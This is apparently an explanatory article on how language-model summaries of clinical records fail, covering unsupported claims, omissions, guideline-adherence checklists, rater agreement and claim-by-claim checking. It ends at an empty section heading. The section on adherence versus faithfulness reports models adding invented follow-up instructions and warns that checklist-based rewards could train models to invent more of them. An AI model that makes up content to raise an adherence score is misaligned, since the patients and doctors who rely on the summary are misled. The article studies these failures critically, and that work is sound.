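# Faithfulness and omission in language-model summaries of clinical documents

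## What a clinical summary must do and how it can fail

A clinical summary condenses a patient's medical record for someone who will not read all of it. Doctors write several kinds: the discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, the brief hospital course inside it, the impression that closes a radiology report, and the note of an outpatient visit. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, now draft all of these. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey (*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*), 30% of physicians reported using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% reported using it to summarize charts.

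A clinical summary can fail by including something the record does not support or by omitting something the reader needs. How much either error matters depends on who reads the summary and what they do next.

### The documents and their readers

According to *Enhancing hospital discharge summary writing skills*, junior doctors typically write discharge summaries, and medical schools rarely teach the task. The information they need is spread across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that about 80% of the data in electronic health records is free text. The writer therefore has to read a lot to find what matters.

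The main readers of discharge summaries are general practitioners and outpatient specialists, who often have little other information about the hospital stay. Chatterton, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, cite studies in which hospital and outpatient doctors communicated directly only 23 to 38% of the time. The twenty primary care doctors they interviewed in California asked for a to-do list at the top, a separate heading for incidental findings (things a test turns up by chance, such as a nodule in the lung or thyroid), and reasons for changes to medicines. One said of incidental findings, "I always get scared that something's going to fall through the cracks." Unnewehr, Siemen and colleagues (2025), in *What do readers need?*, questioned 106 outpatient doctors in Germany. The general practitioners gave most weight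 to diagnoses, treatment plans and medication changes, while the specialists cared more about a logical line of reasoning.

The brief hospital course is the part of the discharge summary that narrates the stay. Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* that clinicians short of time may read it instead of the whole document. They assembled 270,033 clinical notes, each paired with the hospital course a clinician had written. The notes average 2,267 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the hospital courses average 564, roughly a quarter of the length.

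In a radiology report, the radiologist describes the images in a findings section, then summarizes the findings in an impression, also called the conclusion. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. Some 17.4% read only the conclusion, and another 31.8% let the conclusion decide whether they read the findings. More than half (55.7%) copy the conclusion word for word into their own records, and about 7% admitted to a medical error caused by careless reading. Only 7.4% of the physicians invited took part, and most were under 35, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, because physicians copy the conclusion, a finding missing from it will often be missing from the next doctor's note too, and a model may later summarize that note.

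Visit notes commonly follow the SOAP format: the patient's own account (subjective), the examination and test results (objective), the clinician's assessment, and the plan. A model drafting a visit note usually works from a transcript of the consultation rather than a finished written record.

Readers of all these documents also want them short. The Californian doctors complained of "note bloat", and of hospital details such as daily changes in oxygen that no longer mattered by discharge. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared impressions for 200 cancer CT reports in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, a study led by the vendor Rad AI. The impressions averaged 75 words from a general-purpose model and 41 from radiologists. Radiologists rated the longer impressions slightly more complete but much less concise, and clearly preferred the shorter ones. Oncologists showed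 no preference. A good summary therefore omits most of the record, and the difficulty is choosing what to omit.

### Four kinds of error

Researchers judge a summary by comparing it with its source record, the notes, reports, results or transcript that the writer or model worked from. A claim is one checkable statement in the summary, and a source fact is one checkable statement that the record establishes. Faithfulness is the degree to which the record supports the summary's claims, and coverage is the share of relevant source facts that the summary contains.

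Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, asked several open models to summarise a real patient record in at most 1,000 characters. The record comes from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and concerns a man with oesophageal cancer who came in with fever, nausea and vomiting. The examples of errors below come from the summaries by two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Falcon.

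| Error | Definition | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | A claim that the record does not establish | The patient is 45 years old; the record gives no age |
| Contradicted claim | A claim that conflicts with the record | He received antibiotics for 24 hours; staff in fact observed him off antibiotics for more than 24 hours |
| Distortion | A source fact reported with its meaning changed | A biopsy "is recommended"; the hospital had already rescheduled it |
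| Omission | A clinically relevant source fact that the summary leaves out | No mention of the repeat liver tests that the record calls for twice |

The categories overlap somewhat, since a badly distorted fact also conflicts with the record. Studies also use the terms inconsistently. Many call an unsupported claim a hallucination, and Das and colleagues extend the word to omissions, which they call "faithfulness hallucinations". Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarization and found that definitions of inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations varied widely, so two published "hallucination rates" may measure different things. Only one of the 32 studies explicitly analyzed the risk to patients.

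The errors also differ in how a checker can find them. A contradicted claim can be compared with a sentence in the record, but a wholly invented event usually has no such sentence. *CuraView* (2026), which presents a system for detecting errors in discharge summaries, gives the example of an appendectomy that never took place. Records seldom list the operations a patient has not had, so the only sign of the error is a lack of evidence. An omission leaves no sentence in the summary to look up, so the checker has to start from the record, list what matters in it, and find what the summary left out. For this reason, Aali and colleagues had clinicians score comprehensiveness separately from factual correctness.

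Summaries can omit findings even when there is room to include them. The same cancer patient's scan had shown nodules at the base of both lungs, and the report recommended a dedicated chest CT in six months. Summaries by two other models, Gemma2 and LLaMA, omitted both the scan and the nodules, although they used only 505 and 617 of the 1,000 characters allowed.

### One patient, two summaries

An invented case illustrates these errors. A hospital admits a patient with pneumonia. The record holds 12 relevant source facts, 4 of them critical, meaning that the patient's care could go wrong if the next doctor didn't know them. One critical fact is a 9 mm solid lung nodule found by chance on a CT scan. Another is that the doctors stopped apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, after the patient bled. The record contains no follow-up plan for the nodule. Two models each draft a discharge summary.

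| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the record supports | 9 | 12 |
| Claims that it does not support | None | 1: "repeat CT in 3 months" |
| Relevant source facts left out | 3: the nodule, the apixaban stop and one minor fact | None |

### Supported, true and recommended

Summary B's extra line is unsupported because nobody at the hospital wrote down such a plan. A plan in a discharge summary is a record of what the hospital team decided, and a medical guideline can't establish that. The line may still be sensible medicine. The Fleischner Society, an international society for chest radiology, publishes a widely used guideline on nodules found by chance. According to Radiopaedia's summary, the 2017 version advises doctors to consider a CT at three months, a PET-CT (a scan that also shows how actively tissue takes up sugar) or a tissue sample for a single solid nodule larger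 than 8 mm.

Choosing among the options also takes judgement. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, advises referring patients with solid nodules of 8 mm or more to a specialist nodule clinic without delay, with a CT at three months if the specialist cannot see them before then. It adds that the Fleischner guideline does not cover patients under 35 or those with a history of cancer or a weakened immune system. A doctor who reads "repeat CT in 3 months" may assume that someone considered these factors and chose to wait.

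Some researchers object that strict demands for support penalize good clinical writing. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) studied visit notes that a model had drafted from 100 consultation transcripts. They argue that if a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, a note may list a likely peptic ulcer even though nobody mentioned one. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when they counted everything not explicitly stated, but 9.1% under a rule that allowed reasonable medical inference. Human annotators put it at 10.4%. The definition alone can therefore more than triple the measured rate. The researchers also argue that strict checks wrongly flag plans that agree with guidelines, which they consider valid inferences. But even their lenient rule treats a test that the source does not mention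 as hallucinated, and this would include Summary B's repeat scan.

Faithfulness differs from truth because records contain mistakes. One doctor whom Chatterton and colleagues interviewed described medicines being left off discharge paperwork by mistake. A summary that reproduced such a list would be faithful but would still misinform the reader about the patient's treatment. A claim that the record doesn't support can also happen to be true. For example, the man in the MIMIC-IV record may really have been 45.

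In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label unsupported, contradicted and medically incorrect facts separately. In summaries from a small LLaMA model, the clinicians marked 21 unsupported facts, 8 contradicted ones and no medically incorrect ones. General medical knowledge would have been little help in catching these errors, because the statements were medically plausible and wrong only for that patient.

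Guideline adherence is a separate measure, the share of applicable guideline requirements that a summary meets. The requirements usually come from a documentation guideline, which specifies what a clinical document must contain and how to arrange it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires six elements in a discharge summary: the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatments, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for the patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. The Fleischner recommendation is a clinical practice guideline, which covers how to treat or follow up the patient rather than which headings a document needs.

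Summary A could have text under every Joint Commission heading, and a checker who only looks for filled headings would pass it. But its "significant findings" might describe only the pneumonia on the scan. One of the Californian doctors argued that an incidental finding that needs follow-up is also a significant finding, and on that reading Summary A fails the requirement.

### How a model writes a summary

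A language model writes a summary one token at a time. Given the record and an instruction, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats until the summary ends. This procedure does not check the finished summary against the record or against a list of facts to include, so developers have to add such checks separately.

A general-purpose model can summarize from an instruction alone, but developers often adapt it by supervised fine-tuning. They continue its training on pairs, each made up of a source text and the summary that a clinician wrote from it. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, for example, trained a model to write discharge instructions for patients on 28,673 pairs from MIMIC-IV. If *x* is the source text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the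 tokens of the clinician's version, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the standard loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token the clinician wrote next. The loss gives every token the same weight, so "stopped" beside "apixaban" counts no more than a comma. Training also uses the clinician's text as the correct answer, whatever its faults. If clinicians often leave out incidental findings, the model learns to leave them out too.

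Fine-tuning of this kind can make summaries more fluent but less faithful. Seethakantha and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on clinician-written discharge instructions, with the brief hospital course as the source text. Clinicians' ratings for fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53, but the number of hallucinated facts also rose, from 29 to 57, and unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11. A likely reason is that the original writers knew things about their patients that were not in the hospital course, so the model learned to supply such details without a source. Summary B's extra line could arise in much the same way, because in medical writing a recommendation for another scan often follows the mention of a nodule. Further training on clinicians' preferences between summaries can make these errors more or less common.

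### Why Summary A looks safer

Suppose a general practitioner receives one of the two summaries and does not open the hospital record. Summary A is shorter, and every sentence in it is correct. It doesn't mention the nodule or the bleed, so it reads as if the patient had had neither. If the doctor rang the ward to check a few statements, each would prove correct, and the doctor would trust the document more. The same call about Summary B might reveal that nobody had ordered or even discussed a repeat CT, and the doctor might reasonably doubt the other twelve claims. Clinicians' scores for completeness and correctness can also differ. In the Dutch hospital study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries less complete than the physicians' own but gave them similar marks for correctness and the same median total.

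Summary A, however, poses the greater risk to the patient. A doctor who has only Summary A may see apixaban on the practice's own medication list and renew it for someone who has recently bled, and will not know to arrange follow-up for the nodule. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* reports that only about 5% of nodules are malignant, but it puts five-year survival at roughly 65% for early-stage lung cancer and 10% for late-stage disease. Summary B can also do harm if its invented plan delays a referral by three months, but its reader knows that the nodule exists and that the hospital stopped the apixaban, and can question the plan.

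## Turning a guideline into requirements and scoring adherence

Medical organizations write guidelines for doctors, who can use their own judgement where the text is vague. Scoring adherence requires stricter criteria, so evaluators first have to turn the guideline into a list of separate requirements, each with rules for when it applies and what satisfies it.

Documentation guidelines and clinical practice guidelines are turned into requirements and scored in the same way, but a failed requirement is harder to interpret when it comes from a practice guideline. A summary that doesn't name the drugs the hospital stopped is incomplete, but if it shows no follow-up for a lung nodule, the writer may have left the plan out, or the team may never have made one.

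### Splitting the text

"Medication changes, with reasons" contains at least three requirements: the drugs started, the drugs stopped, and the reason for each change. If reviewers score these as one requirement, some will pass a summary that names a new antibiotic but omits a stopped blood thinner, and others will fail it. If they score each requirement separately, they don't have to decide whether a partly complete summary passes.

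Checklists can become long. At Salford Royal Hospital in England, clinicians started from 2013 guidance by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and added points from a workshop with consultants and general practitioners. The final tool had 38 data points and took a clinician about eight and a half minutes per summary (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026, *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*). For newborn intensive care, Singh, Kaur and colleagues drew up 72 fields by expert consensus (2026, *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*). Six deal with jaundice: when it began, the type of light treatment, its dates, the bilirubin values, how these compared with the treatment threshold, and whether the baby had an exchange transfusion.

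For practice guidelines, a useful pattern comes from Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their automated pipeline extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents and recorded a context, an action and a goal for each. The Fleischner Society's advice on larger lung nodules would look like this:

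| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A patient aged 35 or over has a single solid nodule larger than 8 mm, found by chance, and no history of cancer or weakened immune system |
| Action | Consider a CT at three months, a PET-CT or a tissue sample |
| Goal | Find a lung cancer early |

Splitting a guideline into requirements also involves deciding which sentences count as recommendations. When clinicians checked the extraction by Tan and colleagues, they gave no credit for a sentence about long-term rehabilitation after nerve surgery. The advice was sensible and actionable, but the British guideline body NICE had printed it under "Committee comments", not "Recommendations". Overall, the clinicians rated 97% of the extracted recommendations as at least partly correct.

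### Deciding which requirements apply

Adherence is a fraction:

adherence = requirements met ÷ requirements applicable

If a baby never had jaundice, the summary should not lose points for omitting bilirubin values. The simplest way to handle this is to write the condition into the requirement: "If the hospital stopped a drug, the summary names the drug and gives the reason." In a practice guideline, the context supplies the condition, and the checker needs facts about the patient to test it. For the nodule, these are the patient's age, cancer history and immune status. If the record lacks any of them, the checker should report that it can't determine whether the recommendation applies, rather than guess.

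The choice of denominator can change a result a great deal. Singh and colleagues compared summaries for 401 babies, with 72 possible fields each, or 28,872 in total. Their comparison included only 2,614 to 3,142 of these fields, depending on the quality they were scoring, which is between six and eight per baby. Many of the others did not apply to the baby, but the researchers also dropped fields for which the scoring model returned no usable result. A careful report would count these scoring failures separately from the fields that did not apply.

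They report 3.5 omissions per 100 fields for the AI summaries and 9.4 for the clinicians' own, but both rates divide by all 28,872 fields, including those that never applied. This makes both kinds of summary look more complete than they were. It doesn't affect the relative difference, 63% fewer omissions in the AI summaries, because the denominator is the same for both.

### Saying what counts as met

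Under the weakest rule, a requirement is met if there is any text under its heading. A stricter rule specifies what the text must contain. To score completeness, Singh and colleagues gave a field 1 point if it had every required element, with measured values where relevant. They gave half a point if it had at least half of those elements or the description lacked numbers, and no points for a placeholder or a generic phrase.

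The two rules give different results for Summary A, the invented discharge summary that omits the lung nodule and the decision to stop apixaban. Suppose the hospital uses a ten-item checklist: reason for admission, diagnosis, treatments, medication changes, allergies, findings that need follow-up, condition at discharge, appointments, instructions for the patient, and the name of the responsible doctor.

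| Requirement | What Summary A contains | Heading filled | Content complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication changes | The new antibiotic, but not the apixaban stop | Yes | No |
| Findings that need follow-up | The pneumonia, but not the nodule | Yes | No |
| The other eight items | Everything required | Yes | Yes |
| Adherence | | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Even a score of 8 out of 10 overstates how well Summary A follows the guideline, because it gives the apixaban stop the same weight as the doctor's name. The score also depends on how finely the author split the guideline. If the checklist had separate items for drugs started, drugs stopped and reasons for changes, Summary A would fail three of twelve items and score 75%. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same checklist, and failures on critical items need a separate count. Summary A also omits a third, minor fact,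 but this doesn't lower its score because none of the ten items covers it.

Some requirements are hard to turn into a rule. In *Automated Generation of Hospital Discharge Summaries Using Clinical Guidelines and LLMs* (2024), Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues turned guidance from the Royal College of Physicians into a prompt containing a structured list of fields and descriptions, along with one example summary from training material. GPT-4 Turbo used the prompt to write discharge summaries from physicians' notes in MIMIC-III, the collection of hospital records that preceded MIMIC-IV. Eleven clinicians evaluated 53 of the summaries, classifying omissions as safety-critical or minor and additions as hallucinated or irrelevant.

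The researchers concluded that guidelines make good prompts, but that the model was better at manipulating language than at making clinical judgements. Ellershaw's slides on the project give the example of an instruction to "include results of investigations which the GP is likely to monitor". A model can copy a potassium result into a summary without medical judgement, but it needs that judgement to decide whether a general practitioner will want to repeat the test, because the answer depends on why the result was abnormal and which drugs the patient takes home. A checklist author could substitute a firmer rule, such as "include every result that was outside the normal range at discharge". That would be easier to score, but it would fill the summary with results that no general practitioner needs.

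### When the record has no answer

Summaries often fail a requirement because the information was never in the notes. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split 200 physician-written discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into 33,522 separate facts. They used a language model to search the patient's earlier notes for each fact and found support for only 18.8%.

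The physicians didn't necessarily invent the rest, since they also knew things from conversations and handovers and made some decisions on the day of discharge. The test was also strict, because every meaningful detail of a fact had to appear in the notes. Where the researchers had divided long notes into chunks, a single chunk had to support the whole fact, so a correct statement that combined an admission note with a later test result could fail. Even if the true share is two or three times as high, much of what physicians put in their summaries is unavailable to a model that works from the notes alone.

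Missing evidence explains only some of the omissions. Dua and colleagues tested two models and found that, of the 6,301 facts the notes supported, Llama 3.3 included 2,091 and the medically trained Med42 included 2,700. A score that only compares the model's summary with the physician's cannot distinguish these omissions from those of facts that weren't in the notes.

Resident physicians at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, reported the same problem when they reviewed summaries that GPT-4 had written from patients' notes. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, they said that in 3 of the 9 final test cases they would have to consult the treating team because the notes did not contain enough information.

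A checklist should therefore separate what the record contains from what the summary does with it:

| | Summary gives the information | Summary says it is not in the record | Summary is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record contains it | Met, if correct | Omission, plus a false statement about the record | Omission |
| The record does not contain it | Unsupported claim | Gap correctly reported | Gap not reported |

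Scorers must then decide how to score a correctly reported gap. If it counts as a failure, a model can earn the point only by making something up. If it counts as met, a hospital with poor notes can score 100% while general practitioners still lack the information. It is better to leave these items out of the fraction and publish them as a separate number, since they show where the hospital's documentation needs work.

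A statement that something is not in the record also has to be checked. Singh and colleagues' system inserts "Not documented during admission" when a section stays empty. To save cost, however, it cut the source text for most sections to the latest 8,000 characters. For vital signs and nursing notes, at least half of the babies had text that exceeded this limit. The first pass left 2,799 sections empty across the 401 babies, and a second search through related notes produced content for 1,087 of those sections. Without the second search, the next doctor would have read in many of the summaries that something was not documented when it was.

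### Testing whether raters agree

If two clinicians apply the same checklist to the same summary and get different answers, the score depends on who did the scoring as well as on the summary. The percentage of items on which they agree can be a misleading measure of consistency, because two people who mark nearly everything as "met" will agree most of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

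κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians score the same 100 items and each marks 90 as met. They both mark 84 as met and 4 as not met, so they agree on 88%. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor because the purpose of scoring is to find failures, and the clinicians had only four in common out of the ten each found.

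Kappa drops sharply when one mark is much more common than the other. The Dutch hospital study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* used Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. On the 100 items above, the two-category version of Gwet's coefficient is about 0.85. Because the same marks can yield 0.33 or 0.85 depending on the coefficient, a report on a checklist should include the underlying counts as well as a coefficient.

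Researchers also have to decide how to handle partial marks. Tan and colleagues used an LLM judge to score models' answers on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared its scores with those of clinicians. For one task they report a high kappa of 0.84, but they calculated it only from the cases in which both the judge and the clinicians gave a 0 or a 1, about 59% of the total. The excluded cases, in which at least one of them gave a 0.5, are presumably the hard ones, so agreement over the whole set was probably lower.

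Ellershaw and colleagues measured 59.72% agreement among their clinicians, a raw percentage that includes some agreement by chance. With agreement that low, a small improvement after a change of prompt may only reflect a change of reviewer. In a later lecture, *Integrating LLMs into NHS*, Ellershaw added that nobody could repeat the evaluation without the same clinicians, and that each round took one to two weeks.

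Disagreement between clinicians is most useful when researchers calculate it for each requirement. If clinicians agree on allergies but not on "relevant results", whoever wrote the requirements knows to rewrite the one about results.

### What guideline-based systems have achieved

The Imperial team built its prompt around a template that follows the Royal College's guidance and NHS England's standard for discharge documents. The prompt included four example summaries that the resident physicians had picked as the best from an earlier round. The physicians then reviewed summaries of nine cases that the team had kept aside. They would have signed three as they stood, five after minor changes, and one not at all. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share they would refuse to sign runs from 2% to 43%. Only one physician reviewed each case, so agreement between reviewers can't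 be measured. The physicians had also chosen the cases from among patients they had treated.

Their ratings of the "plan and requested actions" section are more informative. They judged it complete in 33 of 42 cases in the first round, 31 of 39 in the second, and 7 of 9 in the final test, or just under 80% each time. Changes to the prompt and the source notes did not affect that figure, although the summaries became much more readable between the first two rounds. A likely reason is that doctors rarely record when they have finished a task, so even with a better template the model has to guess which actions are outstanding.

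The gains over clinicians were much larger in the newborn study. On its 0-to-1 scale for completeness, the AI summaries averaged 0.91 and the clinicians' summaries 0.67. The AI summaries had 1,010 omissions and the clinicians' had 2,703. More than half of that difference came from vital signs, where the clinicians had 1,032 omissions and the AI 119. For medications the gap was small, 489 against 409. Clinicians may have left out routine vital signs on purpose, as the Californian primary care doctors in the previous section would have preferred, but a checklist with a field for every vital sign still counts these as omissions.

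The scores should also be read with caution because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the AI summaries and scored them, which may have biased the scores towards its own style. Clinicians helped to design and validate the rubric but did not do the scoring. The article's results on invented content are also inconsistent. The AI summaries score better for avoiding it in the tables (0.95 against 0.78) but worse in the discussion (0.692 against 0.738).

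Hudson and colleagues used a checklist for a different purpose, to monitor a whole hospital's summaries. Clinicians at Salford had graded 1,876 discharge summaries, and the researchers trained a version of Llama 4 on these grades. They covered three text boxes and simplified the original grades of "poor", "good" and "perfect" to "perfect" or not perfect.

| Text box | Clinicians rated "perfect" | F1 | AUROC |
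|---|---|---|---|
| Actions for GP | 69.5% | 95.1% | 0.962 |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 87.0% | 0.672 |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 93.2% | 0.954 |

F1 combines precision, the share of texts the model called perfect that clinicians also called perfect, with recall, the share of the clinicians' perfect texts that the model found. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a perfect text above an imperfect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model did well on two of the boxes and badly on medication changes, where mistakes can be most dangerous.

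The medication figures are also inconsistent. Hudson and colleagues report that the model correctly identified 97.1% of one class and 73.0% of the other. A model with those rates at a single cut-off must have an AUROC of at least 0.71 (0.971 × 0.730) on the same data, but the reported value is 0.672. Until someone explains the difference, the 87% F1 is weak evidence that the model can judge medication changes.

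The method has clear advantages for tracking trends. Clinicians graded an average of 47 summaries a month, while the model graded all 107,000 from the project period in about 14 minutes. An apparent drop in quality at the end of 2019 was due to small samples and disappeared with 1,000 summaries a month. Individual grading errors matter less for tracking trends, as long as the model makes them at a steady rate.

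The same model would be a poor check on a single patient's summary because it has access only to the summary, not the hospital record. If Summary A's medication box said "Amoxicillin started for pneumonia", the text would be clear, brief and useful, but nothing in it would show that apixaban was missing. The original grades also came from more than twenty clinicians, and nobody had measured how well they agreed.

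### Recognizing a guideline and applying it

The benchmark by Tan and colleagues tests whether models can apply clinical practice guidelines in conversation. For each of the 32,155 recommendations, the researchers generated a conversation in which a simulated clinician follows the recommendation. In the detection task, a model reads the conversation and has to identify the recommendation and the guideline it comes from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician gives the advice, and the model has to write the next reply. An LLM judge checks whether the reply agrees with the recommendation.

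| Model | Recognized the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

All eight tested models recognized recommendations more often than they applied them. Part of the gap comes from the test design, since recognizing advice that is already on the page is easier than producing it. But the models also ranked differently on the two tasks. DeepSeek-R1 recognized more recommendations than GPT-5 but applied fewer, so how well a model knows guidelines doesn't reliably predict how well it applies them. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days, every model recognized a larger share and applied a slightly smaller share than on the full set.

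The judge was sometimes lenient. One guideline recommends the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer. GPT-4o mentioned only that "immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be an option, and the judge accepted this because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. The models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark tests conversations, in which the model acts as the clinician and should offer the advice the guideline recommends. When writing a discharge summary, the model has to report what the team decided, even if the team departed from the guideline. A model that readily supplies guideline advice could therefore score well on this benchmark and still add unsupported plans to summaries.

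### When adherence and faithfulness conflict

Summary B has twelve supported claims and one unsupported line, "repeat CT in 3 months". If the patient is 60, has never had cancer and has a healthy immune system, the Fleischner recommendation applies to the 9 mm nodule, and the unsupported line makes the summary appear to meet this practice guideline. Removing the line would make the summary fully faithful but leave it with no follow-up for the nodule.

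| Follow-up line in Summary B | Practice requirement met | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| "Repeat CT in 3 months" | 1 of 1 | 12 of 13 |
| None | 0 of 1 | 12 of 12 |
| "No follow-up plan found in the record" | 0 of 1 | 13 of 13 |

Models do add lines of this kind to real patients' summaries. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. Most either concerned details that the hospital had removed to protect privacy or were invented follow-up instructions and advice on when to return. A developer who chose among models by guideline adherence alone might prefer the one that invents the most instructions, and training with checklist-based rewards could make the problem worse.

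The extra line raises the score but doesn't improve the care. The practice requirement measures what the hospital team did, and the accurate result is that the record shows no plan. It therefore makes more sense to apply practice guidelines to the source record and use the summary to report the result.

The simplest solution is to leave the recommendation out and state the gap: "9 mm solid nodule; no follow-up plan found in the record." This is faithful and warns the reader that someone still has to act. If the discharging doctor sees the line in the draft, they can decide on a plan and record it, and the summary can then include it as a supported claim. But if the line reaches a busy general practitioner unchanged, they have to look up the guideline or call the hospital.

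The alternative is to keep the recommendation but label it: "Suggestion, not found in the record: for a nodule of this size, the Fleischner guideline advises considering a CT at three months, a PET-CT or a tissue sample." This gives the reader all three options, whereas Summary B presents one as already chosen. The suggestion needs its own checks, including whether the guideline is current, applies to this patient and is accurately worded. Since the models that Tan and colleagues tested could name the right guideline at most 30% of the time, the system should take the text from a stored copy rather than the model's memory.

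*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* tested GPT-4o on 20 cardiology summaries. The model rewrote them for patients and added lifestyle recommendations, and medical experts rated the two parts separately. When the model worked from the full text, the experts agreed that the rewritten summaries were correct in 85% of ratings. They considered the recommendations evidence-based in 88% of ratings but personalized in only 70%. A single adherence score would hide that advice can follow the evidence and still fit the individual patient poorly.

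Labels can also get lost when doctors copy text into their own notes, as many of the French physicians surveyed by Kassab and colleagues do. If a doctor copies only "CT at three months" from a labelled suggestion, the suggestion looks like a plan again. Hospitals can reduce that risk by showing suggestions to the discharging doctor in a separate field from the summary and sending on only those the doctor adopts.

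## Checking what a summary says against the record

A guideline checklist tests whether a summary contains the required information. To find out whether that information matches the patient's record, evaluators usually check one claim at a time. They split the summary into claims, retrieve the parts of the record that bear on each one, label the claim and count the labels. The main result is claim precision:

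claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Splitting, searching and labelling can each go wrong, and two systems with the same reported precision may have done any of them differently. The method is still much better than the scores researchers used before it.

### Why word overlap misses dangerous changes

ROUGE is a long-standing family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, uses single words and combines the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary.

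| Model's sentence | ROUGE-1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Do restart apixaban before the clinic visit" | 0.93 | Reversed |
| "Keep apixaban on hold until the outpatient appointment" | 0.25 | Same |

The dangerous sentence is missing only one of the reference's eight words, while the correct one shares only "apixaban" and "the". A changed dose is just as hard to spot. If a model changes the dose in "amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day" to 50 mg, six of the seven words still match and the score is 0.86.

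Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, found that ROUGE scores and expert ratings ranked models differently. They had models turn hospital courses into plain-language summaries for patients. An older model, trained on about 80,000 examples of doctors' writing, had the highest ROUGE-1 score (43.8, against 38.8 for GPT-4 with five examples), but two medical experts rated GPT-4's summaries higher on every quality they assessed, including consistency with the source. The older model had learned to write like the doctors, which raised its ROUGE score even where the doctors' own text included information that wasn't in the hospital course.

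BERTScore, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling, doesn't solve the problem. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) reports that neither score correlates more than weakly with the number of unsupported facts in consultation summaries.

### Splitting the summary into claims

"CT showed a 9 mm lung nodule; repeat CT in 3 months" contains a supported claim and an unsupported one. A checker that treats it as one unit has to give both claims the same label.

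*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that checks text about a patient against that patient's record, and compares two ways of splitting the text for checking. The system can check whole sentences or "atomic" claims, short statements that a language model writes to express one fact each. The same text yields about 2.2 times as many atomic claims as sentences. Atomic claims also work better for clinicians' notes, which are full of fragments, lists and instructions. In human-written hospital courses, 19.8% of the sentences were too vague or incomplete to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims.

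Splitting a summary into separate claims can introduce errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, then said they showed no heart or lung problem, no endocarditis and no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. The splitter turned this into the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and can't show the eye. The summary's author would be blamed for the splitter's error.

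In *uMedSum*, Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025) first score each summary sentence with a model that estimates whether the source supports it. Their system keeps sentences with a high score, removes those that look clearly unsupported, and breaks only the uncertain ones into smaller facts for another check.

As with checklist items, splitting claims more finely can change the score. If Summary B's 12 supported claims were split into 24 smaller ones and the repeat CT remained a single claim, precision would rise from 92% to 96% with no change to the text.

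### Retrieving the evidence

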